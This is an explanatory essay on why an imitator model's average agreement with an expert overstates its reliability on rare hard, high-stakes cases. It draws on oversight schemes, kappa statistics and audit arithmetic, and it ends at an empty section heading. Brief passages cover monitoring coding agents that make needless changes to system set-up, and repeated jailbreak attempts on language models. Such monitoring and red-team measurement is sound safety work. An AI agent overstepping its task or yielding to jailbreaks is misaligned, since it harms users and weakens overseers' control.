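# Why average agreement with an expert overstates an imitator's reliability on hard cases

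## What does it mean for a cheap model to agree with an expert?

In machine learning, an *imitator* is a cheap model that developers train to reproduce the decisions of an *expert*, or simply use in the expert's place. An expert is a source of good but slow or costly judgment, such as a panel of doctors, a chess program that searches through millions of positions before each move, or a neural network too large to run on a phone. Developers usually judge an imitator by its *agreement rate*, the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the expert. Even a rate of 95% or 99% may be poor evidence that the imitator can replace the expert, since the few cases on which they disagree can be the ones for which people wanted an expert in the first place.

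### Why anyone trains an imitator

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by people in the same occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained a model to make the comparisons as the professionals would. The model was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The team still recommends human graders and does not consider the model a full substitute.

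Delay can matter as much as cost. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammogram-reading system silently alongside the normal service at 12 screening sites in London. The system typically finished its reading 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading typically came after about two days.

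Experts that are programs have similar drawbacks. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that these programs are often slow and use a lot of memory, whereas a trained network answers in a fixed time. They add that, with some exceptions, imitation is meant to replicate the expert, not to surpass it, though this is commonly misunderstood.

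### A human who is almost never asked

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), took this idea nearly as far as it can go. *Human in counterfactual loop* sets out his proposal. The essay is undated and appears on Arbital, an online reference site that carries many of his writings. The proposal dates back to at least 2016, when *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) listed a recommended grant of $50,000 for work on it.

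Christiano considers machines that trade assets, operate heavy equipment or fight wars. A person usually either instructs such a machine or watches it and steps in when necessary, and both arrangements limit the machine to the person's speed. He instead puts the human in what he calls the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin with a very small chance of landing heads (0.001%, or one in 100,000, in his example). If the coin lands heads, the system sends the case to a person, who can think for hours and may reply long after the machine has acted; otherwise, nobody reviews it. In both cases, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads.

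The rare consultations keep the human overseer in practice and provide training data for the system's predictions. This way, one person could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines while reviewing a few decisions a day.

Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the same scheme as ordinary supervised learning in which people keep labelling a random subset of cases after the system is in use. The random choice comes after the system has made its decision, and any case may be chosen. The training cases therefore cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must behave well on the others. This is a strong guarantee, but it concerns behaviour over the whole run of cases, and a random sample contains hard cases only as often as they occur in the world. If a system makes a million decisions a day and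 each has a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen, the overseer reviews about ten a day. If one decision in a thousand is hard, the overseer sees a hard one roughly once in a hundred days.

Christiano acknowledges that much depends on the predictor. A very good one would rarely make errors, and the human it predicts might even make better decisions than a real one, because the predicted human has had time to think. He writes on Arbital that a weak predictor can make errors that a human overseer would have caught, though it might still do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. With the coin set at 0.001%, no human is there to catch errors in 99,999 cases out of 100,000.

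Less extreme versions of the scheme work in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and Brown trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

Even rare feedback can require a lot of human work, as Christiano explains in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. Developers can train any number of models on the same database of questions and human answers, but a human rating applies to an answer that one particular model gave. As that model changes, so do its answers, and people have to keep rating them. Christiano suggests several ways to reduce this work. Developers can train a second model, an evaluator, to predict the human ratings and supervise the first model. They can choose the most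 informative cases for people to rate (active learning), or combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones (semi-supervised learning). The evaluator imitates the human rater, as does OpenAI's trained grader, and the model that learns from it can pick up its errors.

In May 2026, Ye and Benton's *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reported training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, to write plans for experiments in alignment research. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert. For comparison, they first had the expert score every plan Haiku produced in training. Then they had the expert write out its reasoning and score for only some of the plans, trained an evaluator on these judgments to score the rest, and collected a fresh batch of expert judgments every 250 training steps. Haiku became just as good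 with a tenth of the expert judgments. Because the expert was a model, we can only guess how large the reduction would be with human experts. A tenth was still several thousand judgments. If each took an hour, as in OpenAI's study, one professional would need well over a year to make them.

### How developers make the copy and score it

The plainest method is *behaviour cloning*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents it as ordinary supervised learning. The developer records the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each, chooses a type of model, chooses a loss function that measures how far the model's action is from the expert's, and adjusts the model to make the loss small. With M recorded pairs of situation sᵢ and expert action aᵢ, and with π(s) for the action the model chooses in situation s, training minimises

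(1/M) × Σᵢ loss(π(sᵢ), aᵢ).

Another textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), describes this as a loss on average over the expert's demonstrations. The factor 1/M means that the basic method counts every recorded decision equally during training, before anyone calculates an agreement rate. The textbook also notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally, so that the expert's action in a situation can serve as the correct one.

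In *distillation*, the expert is a large model, called the teacher, and the imitator is a smaller one, called the student, which learns from the teacher's outputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate how this differs from cloning with the example of a car at a crossroads. A cloned model learns only that the expert turned right, while a distilled student tries to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, such as 80% on turning right and 20% on turning left. Many people use "distillation" more loosely, for any training of a small model on a large model's outputs, including its written answers.

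For a distilled model, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the agreement rate over n test cases in a form that suits any imitator:

agreement rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[imitator's answer to case i = expert's answer to case i],

where the bracket is worth 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Patwardhan and colleagues had to allow for ties, so they gave half credit when one grader saw a tie and the other had a preference, but they too took a plain mean over samples.

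An agreement rate should be judged against a baseline. OpenAI's grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, which is close to the 71% rate at which the experts agree with each other. A high rate can mislead, because two models that are both usually right will usually agree even if neither has copied the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%.

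Some researchers therefore prefer a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* to compare trained human assessors' grades of search results with grades from small programs. A language model wrote the programs, guided by at most 16 human labels per topic. The version of alpha they used penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones, but it still pools all the documents and gives no extra weight to those that matter more.

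### Agreeing and being right

Because experts make mistakes, an imitator can be wrong when it agrees with one and right when it disagrees. Measuring how often this happens requires a source of truth independent of both. Breast screening has one, because cancers that everybody missed come to light later. In the larger part of their study, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women and used records covering the 39 months after each scan. Google built the system to find cancer, so it is an imitator only in the broad sense of a model that takes an expert's place. The expert here is the screening service as a whole, with its two readers, its panel for disputed cases and its clinic. The service found 876 cancers at the time. Another 336 were interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next appointment. The system flagged 91.3% of the first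 group (about 800 cancers) and 25.0% of the second (about 84).

| | AI system flagged the case | AI system did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening found the cancer | 800 women: they agree and both are right | 76 women: they disagree and the AI is wrong |
| Screening missed the cancer | 84 women: they disagree and the AI is right | 252 women: they agree and both are wrong |

Among these 1,212 women, the system agreed with the screening service 87% of the time and was right 73% of the time. In nearly a quarter of the cases where they agreed, both missed a tumour, though some of those tumours may not have been visible yet.

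Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image-recognition network into a student of the same design. As they gave the student more images to learn from, it agreed with its teacher more but became less accurate. With few images, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. When they used three networks together as a stronger teacher, agreement and accuracy rose together. Later findings are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between agreement and the gains from distillation, which may explain those gains on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. Disagreement is a good sign of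 error only where the expert is clearly the better judge. The argument about hard cases applies in those situations, which are also where people mostly pay for experts.

### The argument in four premises

A *hard case* is one that takes the expert much more time, search or skill than usual. Whether the imitator fails on the case is not part of the definition, since otherwise imitators would fail on hard cases by definition. Expert time can vary widely. Among the 1,320 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues collected, the median task took a professional 4 hours and the longest took 605. The *stakes* of a case are the loss that follows if someone decides it wrongly. Stakes are separate from difficulty, so an easy decision, such as stopping at a red light, can still kill someone if it is made wrongly.

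With these terms the argument runs:

1. Most cases are easy.
2. A few hard cases carry much of the total stakes.
3. Imitators disagree with their experts more often on hard cases than on easy ones.
4. The agreement rate counts all cases equally.

The agreement rate counts every case equally, and most cases are easy, so it mostly reflects performance on easy cases. Disagreements are concentrated in the hard cases, where mistakes do more harm. An imitator can therefore have a high agreement rate and still be unreliable where the expert was most needed. How serious this is depends on how rare the hard cases are and how much harm mistakes on them do.

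Each premise can be false. Some work contains few easy cases, and then the agreement rate is unlikely to be high enough to reassure anyone. The hard cases also may not be the ones with high stakes. An expert sometimes takes a long time to decide because two options are almost equally good, and then choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* describes a class of situations in which only the average matters. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Christiano asks that over T decisions the system lose no more than a constant times ρk√T compared with an ideal system. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision approaches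 zero as T grows. This bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake, and a single irreversible decision can make ρ very large.

The third premise is an empirical claim about machines, and cases that are hard for a person may be easy for a model. Google's system, for example, flagged 84 cancers that the screening service had missed. The fourth premise is true of the agreement rate by definition, but an evaluator can instead weight each case by its stakes or report the hard cases separately.

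## How much failure can a high agreement rate hide?

An agreement rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so simple arithmetic gives the largest failure on hard cases that could lie behind it. Let h be the share of cases that are hard, a_easy the agreement rate on easy cases and a_hard the agreement rate on hard ones. The overall rate A is

A = (1 − h) × a_easy + h × a_hard.

If 5% of cases are hard, an imitator that agrees with its expert on 99% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones has an overall agreement rate of about 96% (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605). Out of 10,000 cases, it disagrees with the expert on 95 of the 9,500 easy ones and 300 of the 500 hard ones. Going from failing every hard case to matching the expert on all of them would raise its overall rate only from about 94% to 99%.

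### What the average alone can rule out

An evaluator often knows A and has a rough idea of h, but has never measured a_hard. The formula still puts a limit on it. Overall disagreement, 1 − A, is the disagreement on easy cases plus the disagreement on hard cases. Neither part can be negative, so the hard cases account for at most the whole of it:

h × (1 − a_hard) ≤ 1 − A.

Dividing by h gives the highest possible failure rate on hard cases, where failure means disagreeing with the expert. Since no failure rate can exceed 100%, the bound is

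failure rate on hard cases ≤ min(1, (1 − A)/h).

| Agreement rate | Bound if 5% of cases are hard | Bound if 1% are hard | Bound if 0.1% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

An imitator with 95% agreement may therefore fail on every hard case if 5% of cases are hard. The imitator in the example could fail on at most 0.0395/0.05 = 79% of hard cases, and it fails on 60%. An agreement rate rules out complete failure on hard cases only if it is higher than 1 − h, where h is the share of cases that are hard. If that share is 5%, agreement must reach 99.5% to guarantee that the imitator fails on no more than a tenth of hard cases.

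OpenAI's trained grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, so it could in principle disagree with them on every case in a group that makes up 34% of the total. But two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so they could disagree on every case in a group that makes up 29%. These are the largest sizes such groups could have, and the real ones may be much smaller.

Political scientists have the same problem with elections. They know a candidate's vote total in a precinct and what proportion of the precinct's voters are Black, but they do not know how Black voters voted, because ballots are secret. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same formula, which it calls an accounting identity, and from bounds of the same form, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953. These bounds need no assumptions but tend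 to be wide.

Researchers can narrow these bounds by comparing precincts with different proportions of Black voters. An evaluator could do something similar with batches of cases. If the imitator in the example agreed with its expert on 96.05% of a batch with 5% hard cases and 87.2% of a batch with 20%, a straight line through the two points would give the correct agreement rates of 99% on easy cases and 40% on hard ones. This works only if the imitator's rates on easy and hard cases are the same in both batches. Jiang and colleagues relax the corresponding assumption about voters. On the real datasets that passed their checks, their method made the bounds about 45% narrower on average, and the narrower bounds still contained the true figure more than 97% of the time.

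Often nobody has marked which cases are hard, so h is unknown too. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unrecognised groups of cases on which a model may do worse, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones. Some of these groups were rare, some had unreliable labels, and in others the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue, so not all were hard in the sense of taking an expert longer. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that industry leaderboards still rarely break results down by group.

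### Counting each case by its stakes

Failing on 60% of hard cases matters little if hard cases are no more important than easy ones. *Stake-weighted agreement* takes importance into account by counting each case in proportion to its stakes. If an easy case has stakes of 1 and a hard case has stakes of r, it is

((1 − h) × a_easy + h × r × a_hard) / ((1 − h) + h × r).

With r = 100, the imitator in the example scores (0.9405 + 2) / (0.95 + 5), which is about 49%. The result depends heavily on r:

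| Stakes of a hard case, relative to an easy one | Hard cases' share of all stakes | Stake-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 96% |
| 10 | 34% | 79% |
| 20 | 51% | 69% |
| 100 | 84% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 41% |

The figure never falls below 40%, the agreement rate on hard cases, however high the stakes of those cases are. If hard cases have lower stakes than easy ones, the plain agreement rate understates the imitator's reliability. Finding out where real work falls in this table would take data.

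An evaluator who knows only that A is 96%, h is 5% and r is 100 can narrow stake-weighted agreement only to between 34%, if all the disagreements fall on hard cases, and 99%, if they all fall on easy ones.

The idea of weighting by importance dates back to at least 1891, when a forecaster named Clayton proposed scoring weather forecasts so that each kind of weather counted in proportion to its importance. Clayton accepted that the weights would be somewhat arbitrary. Murphy (1996) cites Clayton's paper in *The Finley Affair*, a history of early debates about forecast scoring.

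### When the average overstates reliability

Real stakes do not come in just two sizes. A more general formula lets every case have its own. Let sᵢ be the stakes of case i, and let dᵢ be 1 if the imitator disagrees with the expert on it and 0 if they agree. Stake-weighted disagreement is the stakes of the cases with disagreements divided by the stakes of all cases:

Σ sᵢdᵢ / Σ sᵢ = mean(s × d) / mean(s).

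The covariance of stakes and disagreement is defined as

Cov(s, d) = mean(s × d) − mean(s) × mean(d).

It is positive if disagreements tend to fall on cases with above-average stakes, and negative if they tend to fall on cases with below-average stakes. Solving for mean(s × d) and substituting gives

stake-weighted disagreement = mean(d) + Cov(s, d) / mean(s).

The first term, mean(d), is the unweighted average disagreement, or 1 − A. The agreement rate therefore overstates reliability, as measured by stake-weighted agreement, exactly when the covariance is positive. It understates reliability when the covariance is negative and is accurate when it is zero. In the example with r = 100, average disagreement is 0.0395, the mean stakes are 5.95 and the covariance is about 2.77. Stake-weighted disagreement is 0.0395 + 2.77/5.95, or about 51%.

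Economists use the same identity to study productivity. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (2015), Melitz and Polanec split an industry's productivity, with each firm weighted by its market share, into the plain average over firms and the covariance between market share and productivity. If bigger firms are more productive, the industry's productivity is higher than the plain average. In machine learning, *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies the identity to a classifier whose mix of cases changes after its release, weighting each case by how much more common that kind of case has become. An imitator can thus become less reliable even when the stakes stay the same, because it meets more of the cases it gets wrong.

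If all easy cases have the same stakes and all hard cases have the same stakes, the covariance becomes a simple product:

Cov(s, d) = h × (1 − h) × (stakes of a hard case − stakes of an easy case) × (disagreement on hard cases − disagreement on easy cases).

The argument about hard cases holds only if both differences are positive. If either is zero, the agreement rate is accurate no matter how large the other is, so evidence for one cannot make up for a lack of evidence for the other.

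Stakes usually vary among hard cases too, so even a_hard can be misleading. Suppose that half of the hard cases in the example are close calls with stakes of 1, and the other half are critical cases with stakes of 199, so that the average is still 100. If the imitator disagrees with the expert on all the close calls and a fifth of the critical cases, it still fails on 60% of hard cases, but its stake-weighted agreement is now 83% instead of 49%, because most of its disagreements are about choices that hardly matter.

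The covariance does not have to be large to have an effect. If stakes vary as much as they do in the main example, a correlation of only 0.1 between stakes and disagreement is enough to lower 96% agreement to 89%. (In the example itself, the correlation is 0.66.)

Real data suggest that weighting errors by harm can make a model look either less or more reliable. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images. It sorts types of question into three tiers of potential harm, which a language model drafted and the researchers reviewed, and measures the largest share of the workload that a model could answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, changing the tiers' weights from equal to 1, 3 and 9 roughly halved this share on a dataset called SLAKE. On another dataset, GMAI-MMBench, steeper weights raised the share slightly.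 The results probably differed because errors were more common on the more harmful questions in SLAKE but not in GMAI-MMBench.

A disagreement with the expert may also cause no harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calculates the expected loss from failures by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. The second probability depends on the safeguards around the model. If a later check in the example caught nine out of ten wrong decisions on hard cases and none on easy ones, the effective stakes of a hard case would fall from 100 to 10, and stake-weighted agreement would be 79%.

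Srivastava's formula averages severity over harmful failures only. Averaging over all cases instead would again overstate the imitator's reliability. In the example without the later check, the stakes average about 6 across all cases but about 76 across disagreements. Multiplying the 4% disagreement rate by 6 instead of 76 would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of 13.

### An imitator that always gives the same answer

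A model can have a high agreement rate without having learned anything. If the expert calls 95% of cases routine, a program that always answers "routine" agrees with the expert 95% of the time and is wrong on the other 5%. If those are the hard cases, the program fails on all of them, which is the worst result the bound allows.

Such a program would have beaten one of the first tornado forecasters. Murphy recounts that in the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 US districts would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes.

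| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult, since tornadoes were so rare.

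Here the weather takes the place of the expert and tornadoes are the rare cases, though they may not have been the ones that took Finley the most work. The arithmetic is the same. Finley was right about 55% of the tornadoes and 97.4% of the tornado-free occasions, while Gilbert's imaginary forecaster, who never predicts a tornado, was right about none of the tornadoes and all of the rest. Finley has the lower average because tornadoes made up only 1.8% of occasions. He scores higher if an occasion with a tornado counts more than about 2.6 times as much as one without. If it counts 100 times as much, Finley scores 70% and the imaginary forecaster scores 35%.

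The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a different score later that year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm. Finley scores 0.52, and a forecaster who always makes the same forecast scores 0. In effect, Peirce gave the occasions with tornadoes, as a group, the same weight as all the occasions without them, however rare tornadoes were.

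### What Cohen's kappa corrects

Researchers who compare two judges most often deal with the problem of trivial agreement by reporting *Cohen's kappa*, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. If p_o is the agreement rate and p_e is the rate to expect if the two judges gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently of each other, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

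Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for worse. For the program that always answers "routine", the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.95. The expected agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, which is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. Finley's forecasts have an expected agreement of 0.947 and a kappa of 0.36. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on CAWCR's weather-research website, lists the same figure as the Heidke skill score, meteorologists' name for kappa.

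Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If an imitator is right about 95% of the cases an expert would flag as dangerous and 95% of the cases an expert would pass, its kappa is 0.90 when experts flag half of all cases, but 0.26 when they flag 1%. When one answer is rare, kappa can be negative despite high agreement. If two judges each flag three cases out of 100, and no case gets a flag from both, they agree 94% of the time and have a kappa of −0.03.

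Statisticians call this a paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to outcomes that are very common or to judges who strongly favour one answer. Some statisticians prefer other statistics for such data. In one worked example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the judges agree on only one of the two possible answers. Kappa is negative, but the alternatives AC1 and the B-statistic stay close to the raw agreement rate. That is little help to someone who cares about the rare outcome. The two judges with three flags each never agreed on a dangerous case, and a kappa near zero describes that fairly.

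In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check the logs of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) for violations such as needless changes to the computer's set-up. For some kinds of violation, the judges agreed with human annotators very often, but kappa was close to zero or negative because violations were rare. Disagreements were most common in the longest logs, which presumably also take a person longest to read.

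Kappa corrects for how common each answer is, but not for the stakes of each case. Suppose the expert in the main example answers "yes" half the time and the imitator errs equally often in both directions. Expected agreement is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.9605 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.92. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.81 is almost perfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten medical studies of AI graders in which kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. This imitator's kappa is higher than any of those, yet its stake-weighted agreement is 49%. If all its disagreements moved to easy cases, its stake-weighted agreement would rise to 99%, but its kappa would still be 0.92 because kappa depends only on how often each pair of answers occurs.

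Weighted kappa doesn't solve this problem because, like the version of alpha that Agichtein and colleagues used, it weights only the distance between answers. It does help when a small disagreement matters less than a large one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the plain agreement rate made an AI judge look worse than it was. The judge, which graded the structure of proposed laws, gave exactly the same grade as a group of human experts only 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range that the experts reached with each other.

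The mathematician M. H. Doolittle first devised the formula for kappa in 1888. According to Murphy, he considered it a mistake to average over such different kinds of prediction, and wrote that removing chance from these averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

### How few hard cases a random audit contains

A random audit meant to measure a_hard directly would contain few hard cases, the same shortage that Christiano's overseer faces. If 1% of cases are hard, an audit of 1,000 random cases would contain about ten hard ones, and anywhere from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising.

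Suppose the imitator agrees with the expert on all ten. If its true failure rate on hard cases were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the imitator passes all ten hard cases in an audit, the upper limit on its failure rate for hard cases is 26%. An imitator that fails on a quarter of hard cases would have just over a 5% chance of passing all ten. With only four hard cases and no failures, the limit rises to 53%. With one failure in ten, it is 39%.

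The other 990 cases add almost no information about the failure rate on hard cases. If the imitator agrees with the expert on all 1,000 cases, we can bound its overall disagreement rate at 0.3%. Dividing by the 1% share of hard cases bounds the failure rate on them at 30%, which is slightly looser than the bound from the ten hard cases alone.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends approximating the upper limit of the risk as 3/n, where n is the number of patients and is greater than 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications can therefore claim a risk below about 1%. By the exact formula, it takes 29 hard cases without a failure to put the failure rate on hard cases below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and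 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. If only 1% of cases are hard, a random audit needs about 2,900, 29,900 and 299,500 cases to find that many hard ones. Someone who can spot hard cases in advance can sample more of them and avoid most of this work.

Small audits are still worth doing because they catch high failure rates. An imitator that fails on 60% of hard cases has about one chance in 10,000 of passing ten in a row, while one that fails on 10% has a 35% chance.

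Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction for tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. A perfect score is strong evidence only against common failures. On a 520-prompt benchmark, it can rule out a harm rate of 1%. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 as a model that gives one once in 2,000, so a perfect score does little to distinguish the two.

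These calculations assume that the cases are roughly independent. If all ten hard cases in an audit are scans from the same faulty machine, they provide little more information than one case. Weighting by stakes also makes estimates from a small sample less stable. If a hard case has 100 times the stakes of an easy one, one more disagreement among the ten hard cases lowers the plain agreement rate by 0.1 percentage points and the stake-weighted rate by about 5 points.

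## Are a few hard cases really where most of the stakes lie?

The example in which 5% of cases were hard, each with 100 times the stakes of an easy one, used invented numbers. Figures from medicine suggest that stakes can be that uneven, and the time people spend on tasks suggests that difficulty also varies a lot. The argument depends on the hard cases also having high stakes, and data on that is much harder to find.

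### How much of a total the largest few cases can hold

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its few largest values make up a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not. The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is

(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible value and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the largest share p of cases holds

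p^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. The derivation is short. Setting (m/x)^α equal to p shows that the top group starts at m × p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average of all values above a cutoff is the cutoff times α/(α − 1), so the top group's average is p^(−1/α) times the overall average. The group contains a share p of the cases and therefore holds p × p^(−1/α) of the total.

With α = 1.16, the top 20% of cases hold 80% of the total (the 80/20 rule). With α = 1.5, the top 1% hold about 22%. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, the formula no longer applies, and a few values dominate the total in any real sample.

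Another common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The top fraction p then holds Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability p (1.64 if p is 5%). The last two rows of the table show thin-tailed distributions: the exponential, which describes waiting times for random events, and a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fifth of its mean.

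| Distribution | Held by top 1% | Held by top 5% | Held by top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 66% | 80% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 52% |
| Bell curve | 1.5% | 7% | 26% |

A Pareto tail is often hard to tell from a log-normal one in real data. Blenn and Van Mieghem (2016), in *Are human interactivity times lognormal?*, studied the gaps between people's successive actions online, such as sending emails, which earlier researchers had described with power laws like the Pareto. They argue that a log-normal often describes these gaps better, and show that recording log-normal times by the hour instead of by the second can make them look like a power law. For the argument about hard cases, the width of the distribution matters more than whether it is Pareto or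 log-normal. In the log-normal distributions they collected from other research, the width parameter σ ranges from 0.35, where the top 1% would hold about 2% of the total, to 3.2, where the top 1% would hold about 81%.

### How widely difficulty varies

The longest professional task in OpenAI's study took about 150 times as long as the median one. *Think Fast* (2026) describes a similar spread in the public part of HCAST, a set of software tasks from the research organisation METR. Those tasks take skilled people between 1 and 450 minutes. METR timed 140 people over 563 attempts at tasks from the full set. Where nobody succeeded, it used a forecast by the task's creator, so the times for some of the hardest tasks may be guesses. Researchers chose the tasks in both sets, and test designers usually want a range of difficulty, so we can't infer from these figures how common long tasks are in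 ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) comes closer to an ordinary workload. The company had its model estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would take a professional without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, and averages by occupation ranged from about 20 minutes to 2 hours. In a check against software tasks with known times, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so the real differences are probably larger. Users may also avoid giving a chatbot their longest tasks. Anthropic did not report the longest tasks' share of the total time, which is needed to judge whether a few cases hold most of the stakes.

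Even for very quick tasks, the time people take can have a heavy-tailed distribution. Ma, Serota and Holden (2013), in *Distribution of Human Response Times*, found power-law tails in the time people take to respond to a signal, and speculated that harder tasks have wider distributions.

Another way to measure difficulty is to let a language model attempt the same problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

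1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts shrinks exponentially as k grows. After 100 attempts, that chance is practically zero if q is 50%, but still 90% if q is 0.1%. Earlier researchers had found that the average success rate over a set of problems approaches 100% much more slowly, following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this by the number of problems on which the model almost never succeeds. They prove that if the density of problems with success rate q is proportional to q^(b − 1) near zero, then for large k the negative logarithm of the average success rate is proportional to k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A problem takes 1/q attempts on average, so the number of attempts needed has a Pareto tail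 with α = b.

Schaeffer and colleagues found such tails when Pythia, a family of older language models, attempted 128 mathematics problems, and when attackers repeatedly tried to make several newer models answer harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts and so had no tail of very hard ones. A heavy tail does not guarantee that most cases are easy. Most of the models had a low success rate, such as 1% or 10%, even on the problem they solved most often. A human expert may also need very little time for a problem that a weak model fails to solve.

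Theory also gives reason to expect a wide spread. If the time a task takes is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is a sum, so the central limit theorem makes the time approximately log-normal. Blenn and Van Mieghem trace this explanation to Kapteyn in 1903.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) that someone with no idea how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, should start with a probability distribution that looks the same at every scale, which means a power law. After z units of work without success, their beliefs about the total work required follow a Pareto distribution, and the chance that one more unit solves the problem is α/z, where α is a constant. As a simpler approximation, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of effort is equally likely to bring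 success. If real tasks varied like this between 1 minute and 10,000 minutes, a quarter of them would take more than 1,000 minutes and account for 90% of the total time.

However, Cotton-Barratt describes beliefs about problems people need to solve only once, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. He contrasts these problems with repeated tasks such as proofreading, where experience gives a good idea of how long the next task will take. Imitators mostly take over repeated tasks, so his argument only weakly supports a heavy tail in their work.

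### How unevenly stakes are spread

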